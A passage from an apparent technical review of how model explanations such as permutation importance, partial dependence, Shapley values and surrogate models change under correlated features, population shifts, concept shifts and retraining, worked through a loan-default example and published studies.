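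The results still matter to anyone who uses an importance ranking to learn about borrowers, because they need both the model and the explanation to be right. Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting related features into groups, such as credit behaviour or demographics, and reporting importance for each group. They acknowledge that defining the groups can become a research project in itself when many features are correlated.

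### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should ever use impossible cases. Most of the argument has been about Shapley values. In the overdraft example, an applicant with A = B = 1 has a predicted risk of 0.8, which is 0.56 above the average of 0.24. Shapley values divide this difference between the two features. Interventional Shapley values give all of it to A for f₁, all of it to B for f₂, and 0.28 to each for f₃. Conditional Shapley values give 0.28 to each feature for all three models, because knowing either feature reveals the other.

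Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They use nearly the same example, with two features that are always equal and a model that uses only the first. The conditional version assigns importance to the second feature, even though changing it could never change the output. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. An overdraft and a fee may always occur together in the world, but anyone can change one number in the input and leave the other alone. They argue that, because the inputs cause the output, an input's influence should be measured by setting it and letting the others vary as they normally do, which requires no assumptions about causes in the world.

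They also tested both versions on linear models, where they defined a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional values came closer, but this definition is also the formula for the interventional value in a linear model, so the test could hardly have favoured the conditional version. The argument about inputs and outputs supports their position much more strongly.

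The case for interventional explanations is strongest when someone is subject to one particular model. If a lender uses f₁, refunding the fee cannot help an applicant, and only the interventional explanation shows this. It also shows in advance which model's predictions will change if fees and overdrafts stop being correlated. Zhu and Apley make a similar point about a model that adds two strongly negatively correlated features with equal weights. The features nearly cancel in the existing data, so a method that divides up the variance of the predictions gives both almost no importance. If someone later controls the features separately, each will have a large effect. For this reason, Zhu and Apley consider understating the importance of correlated features just as harmful as extrapolating.

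The case for the conditional version starts with f₁, f₂ and f₃ being interchangeable on all the data. Which one training produces may depend on the order of the columns or a random seed. If a scientist reported that overdrafts matter and fees do not because her software returned f₁, her finding would be an accident of training. Conditional values are the same for all three models and never rely on predictions for people who don't exist. Hooker and colleagues have this kind of use in mind, where importance scores estimate something about the true relationship. They distinguish it from a "model audit", which only summarizes how a given model behaves.

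Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the application, and they recommend the interventional one for most uses, where the aim is to explain the model itself. They also show a possible advantage of crediting unused features. Using survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not include body mass index, but conditional Shapley values credited it because it correlates with the features the model used. A similar calculation could show that a lending model relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic the lender had removed, although Chen and colleagues note that a plain analysis of correlations could reveal this too. A drawback is that adding body mass index to the list of features lowered the relative importance of the others, even though the model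 had not changed.

Conditional methods also take a lot of computation, and they need the distribution of each group of features given the others, which analysts rarely know. Chen and colleagues assumed the easiest case, a normal distribution and a linear model, and the exact calculation still has to cover every subset of the features, about a thousand for 10 features and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional SHAP largely impractical for routine use for this reason. A related method, causal SHAP, needs a diagram of which features cause which, and most projects don't have one.

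An alternative is to train a model that divides weight among correlated features. In their gene-expression test, Chen and colleagues first used the lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. They then used the elastic net, which spreads weight across the group by adding a penalty on squared coefficients. Interventional Shapley values recovered more of the true genes from the elastic net than from the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating conditional Shapley values for the lasso from 1,000 samples took six hours on a laptop.

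In the overdraft example, a penalty on squared coefficients would favour f₃, because 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 is half of 0.7². The explanation would then credit the overdraft and the fee equally, which seems appropriate given the data. For the applicant with an overdraft and no fee, f₃ would predict 0.45, halfway between the other two models' predictions, but there would still be no evidence that her risk is close to 0.45.

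## When the population changes and the model does not

An explanation can go wrong even if every combination of features appeared in the training data. Suppose the lender keeps its launch model unchanged while its advertising attracts different people. Overdraft users rise from 20% to 60% of applicants, and people with a variable income rise from 10% to 30%. The two features stay independent, and an applicant with given values of A and B is as risky as before. This is a pure covariate shift, and the model's four predictions are still the true probabilities of default.

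| A (overdraft) | B (variable income) | f(A,B) | Applicants at launch | Applicants now | Defaults now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 720 | 280 | 28 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 80 | 120 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 180 | 420 | 84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 180 | 144 |
| All | All | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 268 |

Shuffling A now changes its value for a fraction 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 of the 1,000 applicants, or 480 people. Predictions move by 0.1 for the 336 of them with a steady income and by 0.7 for the 144 with a variable income. The importance of A is (336 × 0.1² + 144 × 0.7²) / 1,000 = 0.0739. Shuffling B changes its value for 420 people, and predictions move by 0.6 for the 252 of them who use an overdraft. The importance of B is 252 × 0.6² / 1,000 = 0.0907.

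| Explanation | At launch | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance of A | 0.0186 | 0.0739 |
| Permutation importance of B | 0.0130 | 0.0907 |
| Partial dependence rise for A | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Partial dependence rise for B | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Best tree with one split | splits on A | splits on B |

All three tools reverse their ranking, although neither the model nor the relationship between features and defaults has changed. The interaction causes this, because a variable income raises the prediction only for overdraft users, who are now three times as common. If the model added up separate effects of A and B, the rises in the dependence plots would have stayed the same. The permutation scores would still have changed, because they also depend on how much each feature varies.

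The tools can reverse their rankings at different times. If overdraft use had grown while variable incomes stayed at 10%, the dependence plots would have switched order once overdraft users passed 27% of applicants, but the permutation scores and the tree would have switched only at 44%. Between 27% and 44%, a lender would get opposite rankings from its plots and its importance scores.

### Stale and recomputed explanations

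Both columns of the table are correct for the applicants they were calculated from, but the launch figures are out of date as a description of current applicants. A manager who compares the two reports may also wrongly conclude that the model has started to give more weight to income.

No applicant's prediction has changed. The individual curves for B are still flat for people without an overdraft and still climb from 0.2 to 0.8 for people with one. Only the number of each kind has changed, from 800 flat and 200 rising curves to 400 flat and 600 rising. Separate dependence plots for the two overdraft groups would therefore still show rises of 0 and 0.6 and need no updating.

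*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a feature's importance in the population, ψⱼ(P), from the importance induced by fitted models, φⱼ. Both depend on the distribution P, so a feature has no single importance that holds for every population, and a better estimator wouldn't change that.

The model's mean squared error also rises, from 0.104 to 0.132, because more applicants now belong to groups whose outcomes are hard to predict even with the true probabilities. Despite the higher error, the model has become more useful compared with a constant prediction, because it now explains 33% of the variance in outcomes instead of 9%.

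The lender can update the plots and the surrogate at once, but permutation importance has to wait for outcomes. One shortcut is to reweight the old cases, whose outcomes the lender already knows, by the ratio of each group's new share to its old share. In the loan table the weights are:

- no overdraft, steady income: 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39
- no overdraft, variable income: 0.12 / 0.08 = 1.5
- overdraft, steady income: 0.42 / 0.18 = 2.33
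- overdraft, variable income: 0.18 / 0.02 = 9

The lender can draw old cases in proportion to these weights and run the usual shuffles on the resulting table. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces this kind of weighting to Shimodaira and warns that it can be unstable in finite samples. In this example, the 20 launch applicants with both features now carry 18% of the total weight, so a few unusual outcomes among them would distort the result. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 weighted cases hold about as much information as 346 unweighted ones.

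Raising every weight to a power λ below 1 makes the estimate steadier but leaves the correction for the shift incomplete. With λ = 0.5, for example, the largest weight falls from 9 to 3. Reweighting also relies on the relationship between features and outcome staying the same, which the lender can't confirm until new outcomes arrive. Nor can it make up for cases missing from the old data. If all of a bank's past customers paid an overdraft fee, the bank has no cases it can reweight to represent applicants who used an overdraft without a fee.

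### Choosing the reference data

An analyst can also change the reference data by choosing different data, even if the population stays the same. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, trained a classifier to detect heart disease and then searched for changes to the data that would alter one feature's partial dependence plot. The curve rose steadily in the original data, but the trend disappeared in the altered data, and the ALE curve changed as well. Yet each feature had almost the same distribution in both versions, and the model's predictions differed by only 0.07 on average.

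The altered data was designed to mislead, so we can't tell from the test how often this happens by accident. The test does show that comparing features one at a time is a weak check on whether two data sets will give the same explanation. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes a similar point about detecting shifts in which only the dependence between features changes.

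The choice of data sometimes determines which question an explanation answers. Woźnica and colleagues illustrate this with a credit score equal to 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. Defaulters average 25 in wages and 40 in savings, while repayers average 75 and 60. One customer has 40 in wages and 35 in savings. The paper appears to swap the two features when describing the customers, so these figures use the order that fits its results.

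| Reference data | Shapley value of wages | Shapley value of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | +25.0 | −3.3 |
| Repayers | −58.3 | −16.7 |

The applicant's wages are a strength when she is compared with defaulters but her biggest weakness when she is compared with repayers. If the reference data contain everyone, her wages count in her favour only when more than 70% of the people in the data are defaulters. A customer who wants to know how to get a loan should use the comparison with repayers, because her wages look fine in the comparison with defaulters. The contribution of her wages changes sign with the reference data even though the model is linear with no interaction, so a simpler model would not have prevented this.

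The same thing happened with a gradient boosting model on real credit data. For one applicant, monthly income was the most important feature when the reference data were all customers or only those who repaid. When the reference data were defaulters, late payments and the use of existing credit mattered more, and the contribution of credit use changed sign.

Woźnica and colleagues want auditors to specify which data a company must use for its explanations. They suggest the training data because of its direct link to the model, and they also recommend comparing several data sets. Fixing the data in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering sample. But after the population shifts, an explanation based on training data describes people who may no longer be typical applicants, so an auditor who cares about current decisions would also need recent data.

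### How far a dependence curve can move

A lender may want to know how wrong an old plot could be before drawing a new one. Baniecki and colleagues derive a limit for partial dependence. Let p and p′ be the old and new distributions of the other features, X_C. At a given value x_S of the plotted feature, the curve moves by

PD(x_S) − PD′(x_S) = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) [p(x_C) − p′(x_C)] dx_C

Suppose that no prediction is larger than M in absolute value. (Baniecki and colleagues call this constant B, which is the name of a feature in the loan example.) Replacing f by M and the difference by its absolute value can only make the integral larger, so

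|PD(x_S) − PD′(x_S)| ≤ M ∫ |p(x_C) − p′(x_C)| dx_C = 2M · d_TV(p, p′)

The total variation distance d_TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The loan model's curve for A averages over B, the only other feature. The share of variable incomes rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the share of steady incomes falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so d_TV = (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The largest prediction is 0.8, so the curve can move by at most 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. At A = 1, it moves by 0.12, from 0.26 to 0.38.

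The limit is loose because it does not account for how much the predictions vary. Both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from f leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of the predictions gives a tighter limit, the range of the predictions times d_TV. With A = 1, the predictions run from 0.2 to 0.8, so the limit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which equals the observed move. With A = 0, the prediction is 0.1 for everyone, so the curve cannot move. For any model that outputs probabilities, the range is at most 1, so the curve moves by no more than d_TV.

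With many features, even the tighter limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. If ten independent yes/no features each went from 10% to 30% yes, the total variation distance between their old and new joint distributions would be 0.59, so the limit would allow the average probability to move by up to 0.59.

Baniecki and colleagues also give a case in which a shift determines the whole plot. Their model predicts 1 if two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If x₂ is uniformly distributed between a and b, with a ≤ 0 ≤ b, the partial dependence on x₁ is

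- b / (b − a) if x₁ is positive
- −a / (b − a) if x₁ is negative

(The paper omits the minus sign in the second line, but without it the probability would be negative.) When x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, the plot is flat at 0.5. When x₂ ranges from −1 to 3, the curve jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as x₁ becomes positive. When x₂ ranges from −3 to 1, the curve drops from 0.75 to 0.25 instead. An analyst could therefore report that x₁ has no effect, a positive effect or a negative effect in the same model, depending on the range of x₂.

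For ALE, the limit depends on how fast the predictions can change rather than how large they are:

|ALE(x_S) − ALE′(x_S)| ≤ 2L · (x_S − x_min) · max d_TV

Here L is the largest possible change in the prediction per unit change in the features, and x_min is the starting point of the curve. The last factor compares the distributions of the other features among people with the same value of the plotted feature, at the value where those distributions differ most. The limit grows along the curve because ALE adds up small steps, so a change in one step affects every later point. The limit doesn't apply to random forests or other tree-based models, because their predictions jump at each threshold and no finite L exists.

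The two curves also respond to different shifts. For the model f = x₁x₂ discussed earlier, if the correlation between the features rises from 0 to 0.5, the partial dependence curve stays at zero but the ALE curve changes from flat to U-shaped.

### Tests with noise and randomised weights

Baniecki and colleagues measured how far curves move in practice, using neural networks trained on credit records, diabetes records and simulated data. They kept each network fixed and altered the two most important features other than the plotted one. One version added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.25. The other used a genetic algorithm to search for the alteration that moved the curve most, while keeping each value within its feature's observed range.

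The search could usually change the explanation drastically for the diabetes network, but it often had little success on the simulated data. On average, partial dependence moved less than the conditional average, probably because partial dependence averages over all cases, while each point on the conditional curve uses only the few cases close to it.

A curve can barely change and still describe the model poorly. Baniecki and colleagues tested this by keeping the data fixed and adding noise to the networks' weights, one layer after another from the output backwards. They used six data sets, with 20 repetitions each. An explanation that describes the model should change when the model does. Partial dependence and the conditional average changed clearly, but in many cases ALE changed much less, even when the noise was severe enough to reduce the network's accuracy.

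They conclude that ALE often fails this test. Part of the gap may arise because ALE adds up differences between predictions, so damage that raises or lowers all predictions together affects its shape much less than it affects the height of a partial dependence curve. Either way, an unchanged ALE curve does not prove that a lender's model is unchanged.

When the model changes, its partial dependence curve can move by at most the largest difference between the old and new predictions over all possible inputs, including inputs that never occur. In the overdraft-fee example, f₁ and f₂ agree on every real applicant but differ by 0.7 on the impossible ones, and their curves for A differ by up to 0.56.

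### Old surrogates on new applicants

A surrogate's predictions also depend on the launch population, because fitting minimizes error on those applicants. The launch tree that splits on A predicts 0.10 without an overdraft and 0.26 with one. On the new applicants, its mean squared error is 0.42 × 0.06² + 0.18 × 0.54² = 0.054, more than eight times the 0.00648 at launch. The variance of the model's predictions grows by a smaller factor, from 0.0106 to 0.0642, so the share that the tree explains falls from 39% to 16%.

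| Surrogate from launch | Variance explained at launch | On new applicants | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | −29% | 0% |
| Split on B | 12% | 4% | 42% |
| Split on A | 39% | 16% | 29% |
| Linear formula | 51% | 44% | 72% |
| One split on "both A and B" | 86% | 95% | 97% |
| Split on B, then on A if B = 1 | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Split on A, then on B if A = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

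Two of the approximate surrogates improve without refitting because they are exact for people with both features, who used to be rare and now account for most of the variance. Anyone using an old surrogate needs to know where it is wrong, because they can't predict from its overall fidelity at launch whether a shift will help or harm it.

The measure of fidelity also matters. If the lender rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 0.5, the model now rejects 180 applicants and the launch tree still rejects nobody. Agreement falls from 98% to 82%, but many people would still consider 82% high.

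In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) created a shift in the California Housing data set to test a surrogate on real data. He trained a neural network only on the middle 80% of the income distribution, fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions, and tested both on the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes and the 10% with the highest. Splitting the data by a feature doesn't change the relationship between features and prices, so this is a covariate shift. Unlike the loan example, it also forces both models to extrapolate, because the training data included no incomes from either tail.

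| Homes | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% of incomes | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

(The errors are root mean squared errors in predicting house values.)

Eshbaugh attributes the sharp fall in R² in the low-income tail to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour there. That may be right, but R² also depends on how much the network's predictions vary. If the network predicts similar prices for all low-income homes, R² can fall even though the typical gap between surrogate and network is no larger than for other homes. Reporting the average gap in each group would distinguish the two explanations.

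In the high-income tail, the surrogate matches the network's predictions about as well as it does in the middle of the income range. But the network's error has risen so much there that the surrogate now predicts prices better than the network does. A user who monitored only fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate matches the network, would not have noticed the problem.

Simplified descriptions of language models can have the same problem. Researchers sometimes use singular value decomposition to reduce a model's internal vectors to their main directions of variation, then study the simplified model. In experiments, the simplified models matched the original more closely on data like the training data than on tests of systematic generalization. In some cases the simplified model failed to generalize when the original did. In others it generalized better than the original, which could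 lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the original follows a general rule.

### Surrogates built for the worst case

An analyst who expects a shift but doesn't know what kind can try to prepare the surrogate for it. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) starts from a case like the duplicated overdraft columns, in which the model uses only x₂ and a surrogate with perfect fidelity uses only x₁. If the two features become independent, and each is positive half the time, the surrogate agrees with the model in only half of all cases.

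Their method, ROPE, replaces the usual goal of small average error with

minimize over g: max over δ in Δ of E[L(g(X + δ), f(X + δ))]

where g is the surrogate, f the model and δ a shift that moves every case in the same direction. The set Δ contains shifts of limited size that mostly affect a few features. Since this maximum is hard to compute, ROPE minimizes an upper bound in which every case gets its own worst shift. For linear surrogates, training repeatedly finds an approximate worst shift and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error there. For rule-based surrogates, it tries a random sample of shifts.

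Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a bound for such surrogates when the average worst-case gap between surrogate and model is at most ε. If one feature changes by an amount that Δ allows, the change in the surrogate's prediction differs from the change in the model's by at most 2ε on average. Ordinary fidelity doesn't guarantee this, as the surrogate that used only x₁ shows.

A version of the one-split loan tree built to minimize worst-case error limits the damage from a change in applicants, but is less accurate at launch. If the mix of applicants could become anything, this tree would still split on A, but it would predict 0.5 for overdraft users, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. Its mean squared error can never exceed 0.09, while the launch tree's would reach 0.29 if everyone had both features. At launch, however, the worst-case tree has an error of 0.018, nearly three times that of the launch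 tree. On the new applicants, both trees happen to have an error of exactly 0.054, so in this case the lender would have accepted a larger error at launch for no improvement later.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of defendants on bail, school pupils and hospital patients. Each data set came from two places, such as two states. They fitted the surrogates on data from one place and tested them on data from the other. The table shows the share of cases on which the surrogate and the neural network agreed, first in the original place and then in the new one.

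| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE (rules) | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one set of rules | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

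The single logistic regression lost very little fidelity, but it started with less, and even in the new places it never did better than LIME. The version with separate rules for each subgroup did best everywhere, before and after the shift. Comparing that version with LIME and SHAP is fairer, because their explanations also combined several local models. MUSE is an even closer comparison, because it also has rules for a matching number of subgroups but fits them only to the original data. It lost 21% to 23% of its fidelity in the new places, against 3% to 7% for ROPE's subgroup rules. This suggests that the worst-case training accounts for much of the robustness, although the two methods form their subgroups differently.

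Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP lost less fidelity than MUSE because they fit their surrogates to artificially altered inputs as well as real ones. However, altered inputs can differ from the training data. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019) compared LIME's altered inputs with similar training cases for 717 text documents. With samples of 20 or more, a statistical test detected a difference for every document. LIME therefore fits its surrogate to a shifted population even at launch, and Akhavan Rahnama and Boström judged its fidelity to be not much better than random.

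### Later methods

*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) presents PRoFILE, a method for scoring feature importance in individual cases. PRoFILE trains a second network alongside the model to estimate the model's loss on each input. To score a feature, it masks the feature, for example by setting it to zero, and records how much the estimated loss rises. Because it estimates the loss, it doesn't need outcomes for new cases, which would remove the long wait for outcomes that permutation importance requires.

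The tests of PRoFILE used simulated data with changed correlations or variances, and images with blur and other corruptions. Masking the features that PRoFILE ranked highest changed the model's predictions more than masking the top features from LIME, SHAP or a similar method called CXPlain, except on one kind of blur, where the results were comparable. The test somewhat favours PRoFILE, which also ranks features by masking them. A lender couldn't add PRoFILE to a frozen model, because the network that estimates the model's loss has to train together with the model and influences its parameters. The loss estimates may also be wrong for people unlike any in the training data.

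More recently, *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applied the idea of a robust surrogate to models of networks, such as molecules or social connections. Its surrogate can also handle weighted graphs, in which connections have different strengths. The paper reports that the surrogate keeps the original model's accuracy and gives substantially similar explanations. That comparison uses the original unweighted graphs, so it confirms that the surrogate still matches the model on familiar inputs.

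Reporting fidelity in more detail takes less work. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines a surrogate's faithfulness on a stated "use set" of cases, and recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. For the launch tree, the lender could publish the gap between tree and model for each kind of applicant: 0 without an overdraft, 0.06 with an overdraft and a steady income, and 0.54 with an overdraft and a variable income. These gaps stay the same as long as the model is frozen. After the shift, anyone who knew the new number of applicants of each kind could calculate the tree's error of 0.054 without running the model.

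## When the relationship changes or the model is retrained

In a concept shift, applicants can stay the same while their risks change. Suppose a new insurance scheme covers gaps in people's income. The mix of applicants is the same as at launch, but overdraft users with a variable income now default with probability 0.2, the same as those with a steady income. The lender keeps its launch model, which still predicts 0.8 for this group.

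Partial dependence plots and surrogates don't use outcomes, so neither changes. The plot for B (variable income) still rises by 0.12, and the tree that splits on A (overdraft use) still explains 39% of the variance in the predictions. Both still describe the model correctly. They mislead only readers who take them to describe borrowers, because a variable income no longer raises anybody's risk.

### Zero and negative importance

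Permutation importance depends on outcomes, so it can react to the change. Write p(A,B) for the new true probability of default and B′ for the shuffled value of B. Because A and B are independent, shuffling leaves the overall distribution of predictions as it was. The squared predictions therefore cancel, and under squared loss only the products of outcome and prediction remain:

e_switch − e_orig = 2E[Y f(A,B)] − 2E[Y f(A,B′)] = 2E[Cov(p(A,B), f(A,B) | A)]

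The importance of B is twice the covariance between true risk and predicted risk among people with the same A, averaged over the two overdraft groups. Without an overdraft, the prediction is always 0.1, so the covariance is zero. Among overdraft users, the prediction rises by 0.6 with a variable income, and B has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If their true risk rises by Δ, then

Importance of B = 2 × 0.2 × 0.09 × 0.6 × Δ = 0.0216Δ

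At launch Δ is 0.6, which gives 0.01296, as before. The table compares this with two concept shifts. In the first, income stops mattering. In the second, the two risks among overdraft users swap, so steady earners default with probability 0.8 and people with variable incomes with probability 0.2.

| | At launch | Income stops mattering | Risks swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk, overdraft and steady income | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
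| True risk, overdraft and variable income | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error of the frozen model | 0.1040 | 0.1112 | 0.1760 |
| Importance of A | 0.01856 | 0.00512 | 0.02240 |
| Importance of B | 0.01296 | 0 | −0.01296 |
| Partial dependence rise for B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The model still uses income exactly as before, although an importance of zero usually suggests that a model ignores the feature. A lender that rejects anyone with a prediction above 0.5 still turns away every overdraft user with a variable income. The importance is zero because shuffling income moves the prediction of 0.8 from some overdraft users to others who are equally risky.

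The feature also increases the model's error, which would fall from 0.1112 to 0.1047 if the model predicted its average of 0.26 for every overdraft user. In general, using B gives a lower error than averaging it out in this way only if its importance is above 0.00648, half the launch value. Below that, the model would predict better without income, even if its importance is still positive.

A negative importance score means the model predicts better with shuffled incomes than with the real ones. After the swap, shuffling B lowers the error from 0.176 to 0.163 because the model has the direction of the effect wrong. Fisher and colleagues point out that when such a model exists, there is often another that predicts at least as well without relying on the feature. Here, predicting 0.26 for every overdraft user would lower the error further, to 0.157.

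Small negative scores also occur by chance. In a sample of 1,000 applicants for whom income has stopped mattering, the score for B has a standard error of about 0.0025, even if the analyst averages over every possible shuffle. Most of this error comes from the 20 or so people who have both features. A score of −0.002 is therefore no evidence of a reversal, but −0.013 would be.

Some concept shifts leave the importance of B unchanged. If everyone's risk rises by 0.1, the model's error rises to 0.178, but the covariances and both importance scores stay the same. Or suppose the risk for people with a variable income and no overdraft rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The model doesn't use income for people without an overdraft, so the importance of B stays at 0.01296. The importance of A falls to 0.0096 instead, and an analyst might look for the problem in the wrong feature.

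When features are correlated, a change in importance can mislead an analyst about which feature's effect has changed. For a linear model with coefficients β₁ and β₂, Fisher and colleagues give the importance of the first feature as 2β₁[Cov(Y,X₁) − β₂Cov(X₁,X₂)]. Suppose two features have variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 and coefficients of 1. If the model is correct at launch, each has an importance of 2. If the true effect of the second feature then reverses from 1 to −1, the importance of the first drops to zero, although its own effect hasn't changed.

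### Explanations that outlive their model

Once the lender retrains, the launch explanations describe a model it no longer uses. If it retrains after the swap, the new model predicts 0.8 for overdraft users with a steady income and 0.2 for those with a variable one. The partial dependence plot for B now falls from 0.24 to 0.12, whereas at launch it rose from 0.12 to 0.24. But the importance of B is still 0.01296, because the measure squares the change in the prediction. A lender that compared only this score before and after retraining would conclude that the role of income had not changed.

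*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outdated explanation can mislead a loan applicant. A lender rejects her application and tells her that her low salary was the main reason. She raises her salary and applies again, but a model update has since made her credit score the main factor, so the higher salary helps her less than she had reason to expect.

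This can happen even when the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same. In the overdraft-fee example, training might produce f₁, which uses only the overdraft, in one quarter and f₂, which uses only the fee, in the next. The importance of the overdraft would then fall from 0.1568 to zero with no change in accuracy. Perfect duplicates are an extreme case, but Fisher and colleagues' ranges of importance reflect the same problem among models of nearly equal accuracy.

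Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, measured how much feature rankings vary when models are retrained. They trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies would travel by air rather than by truck or ship, using 5,964 records and 47 features. They retrained each model 20 times with different random seeds and data splits, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value each time. To compare two rankings, they divided the number of features in both top fives by the number in either. Lists that share four features score 0.67, and lists that share three score 0.43.

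The average score between retrainings was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest, but only 0.38 for the baseline neural network. The average score between different kinds of model was 0.44, although their average accuracies were all between 83.3% and 86.8%. The destination country accounted for much of the feature importance in the linear model and the smaller networks, while the tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on quantity, price and weight.

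Each ranking used only 100 test shipments, so some of the variation between retrainings comes from the choice of shipments. The differences between kinds of model seem real. Replacing a model's five top-ranked features with their averages changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for random features, so the rankings identified features that the models used.

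### Training choices that keep explanations stable

Meyer and colleagues asked which training choices limit the change in explanations when an organisation updates a neural network. Their explanation of a prediction is its gradient, the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature. They first bound the change in the network's parameters, from θ₁ to θ₂:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L · d(D₁, D₂) / γ) + C

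Here d(D₁, D₂) is the distance between the old and new training data, L measures how sharply the model responds to its inputs, and C is a constant expected to be small. The analyst controls γ, the weight decay, which penalizes large parameters during training. Quadrupling γ halves the first term. The paper then shows that the change in the gradients is at most the change in the parameters times a sensitivity factor. For a simple network, the bound on this factor is lower when the parameters are small and the activation function is smooth.

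The proof assumes that training finds a unique best solution and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for real networks, so Meyer and colleagues used the bounds only to predict which choices should help, and tested those predictions by experiment. In one test, they trained networks on World Health Organization data from before 2012 to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the median, then retrained from scratch on data that included later years.

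| Activation function and weight decay | Change in gradients | Agreement of top three features | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (has a sharp corner), none | 0.295 | 0.63 | 93.7% |
| ReLU, 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.64 | 93.7% |
| ReLU, 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 92.5% |
| Softplus (smooth), 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.72 | 93.2% |
| Smoother softplus, 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.77 | 92.6% |

(Agreement is the share of a country's top three features that stay in the top three and keep their sign.)

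Both choices helped, but the strongest versions lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The highest weight decay setting reduced the change in gradients by 99% but raised agreement only from 0.63 to 0.73. Weight decay probably makes the gradients smaller, so the difference between two gradients shrinks even if the ranking of features still changes. Of these two measures of stability, the agreement score is closer to what a person receiving an explanation would notice.

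Meyer and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning, which continues training from the old parameters, over retraining from scratch. With ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001, the parameters moved by 1.53 after fine-tuning and 3.50 after retraining. The gap was smaller for gradients, which changed by 0.122 after fine-tuning and 0.150 after retraining. Lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer passes through the data also made explanations more stable. Among tree-based models, random forests were generally more stable than single trees, but limiting tree depth did not always help.

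The choice of explanation method mattered more than any of these settings. In a test on loan applicants, Meyer and colleagues added a little random noise to the training data and retrained the model. The share of applicants whose top five features stayed the same, with the same signs, was 1% for plain gradients, 7% for LIME, 9% for SHAP and 90% for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of a case.

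Meyer and colleagues measured stability, not fidelity, so their result doesn't make SmoothGrad the best explanation. A method that returned the same five features for everybody would score 100%. They also studied explanations of single predictions, and a global ranking may well be steadier because it averages over many cases.

Later work tries to control stability directly. *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (Bertsimas et al., 2024) selects each retrained model for both accuracy and similarity to earlier models, and reports consistent SHAP importance across updates. In an industrial study, *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), the SHAP ranking stayed nearly the same through repeated updates of a model that predicts a property of flue gas, even though both the inputs and their relationship to that property had drifted. The study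 takes this consistency as a sign that the importance analysis is accurate. But all three update methods used transfer learning, which starts from an existing model, so the ranking may have persisted partly because each new model kept much of the previous one.

### A test on fraud detection

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested old explanations on about 590,000 card transactions in time order. He trained an isolation forest on the first 60% and divided the rest into four equal windows. An isolation forest detects unusual cases without using outcomes. Its trees split the data at random until they separate the cases from one another, and transactions that need fewer splits get higher anomaly scores. Ozechi kept the first model frozen and trained four others, each on a single later window.

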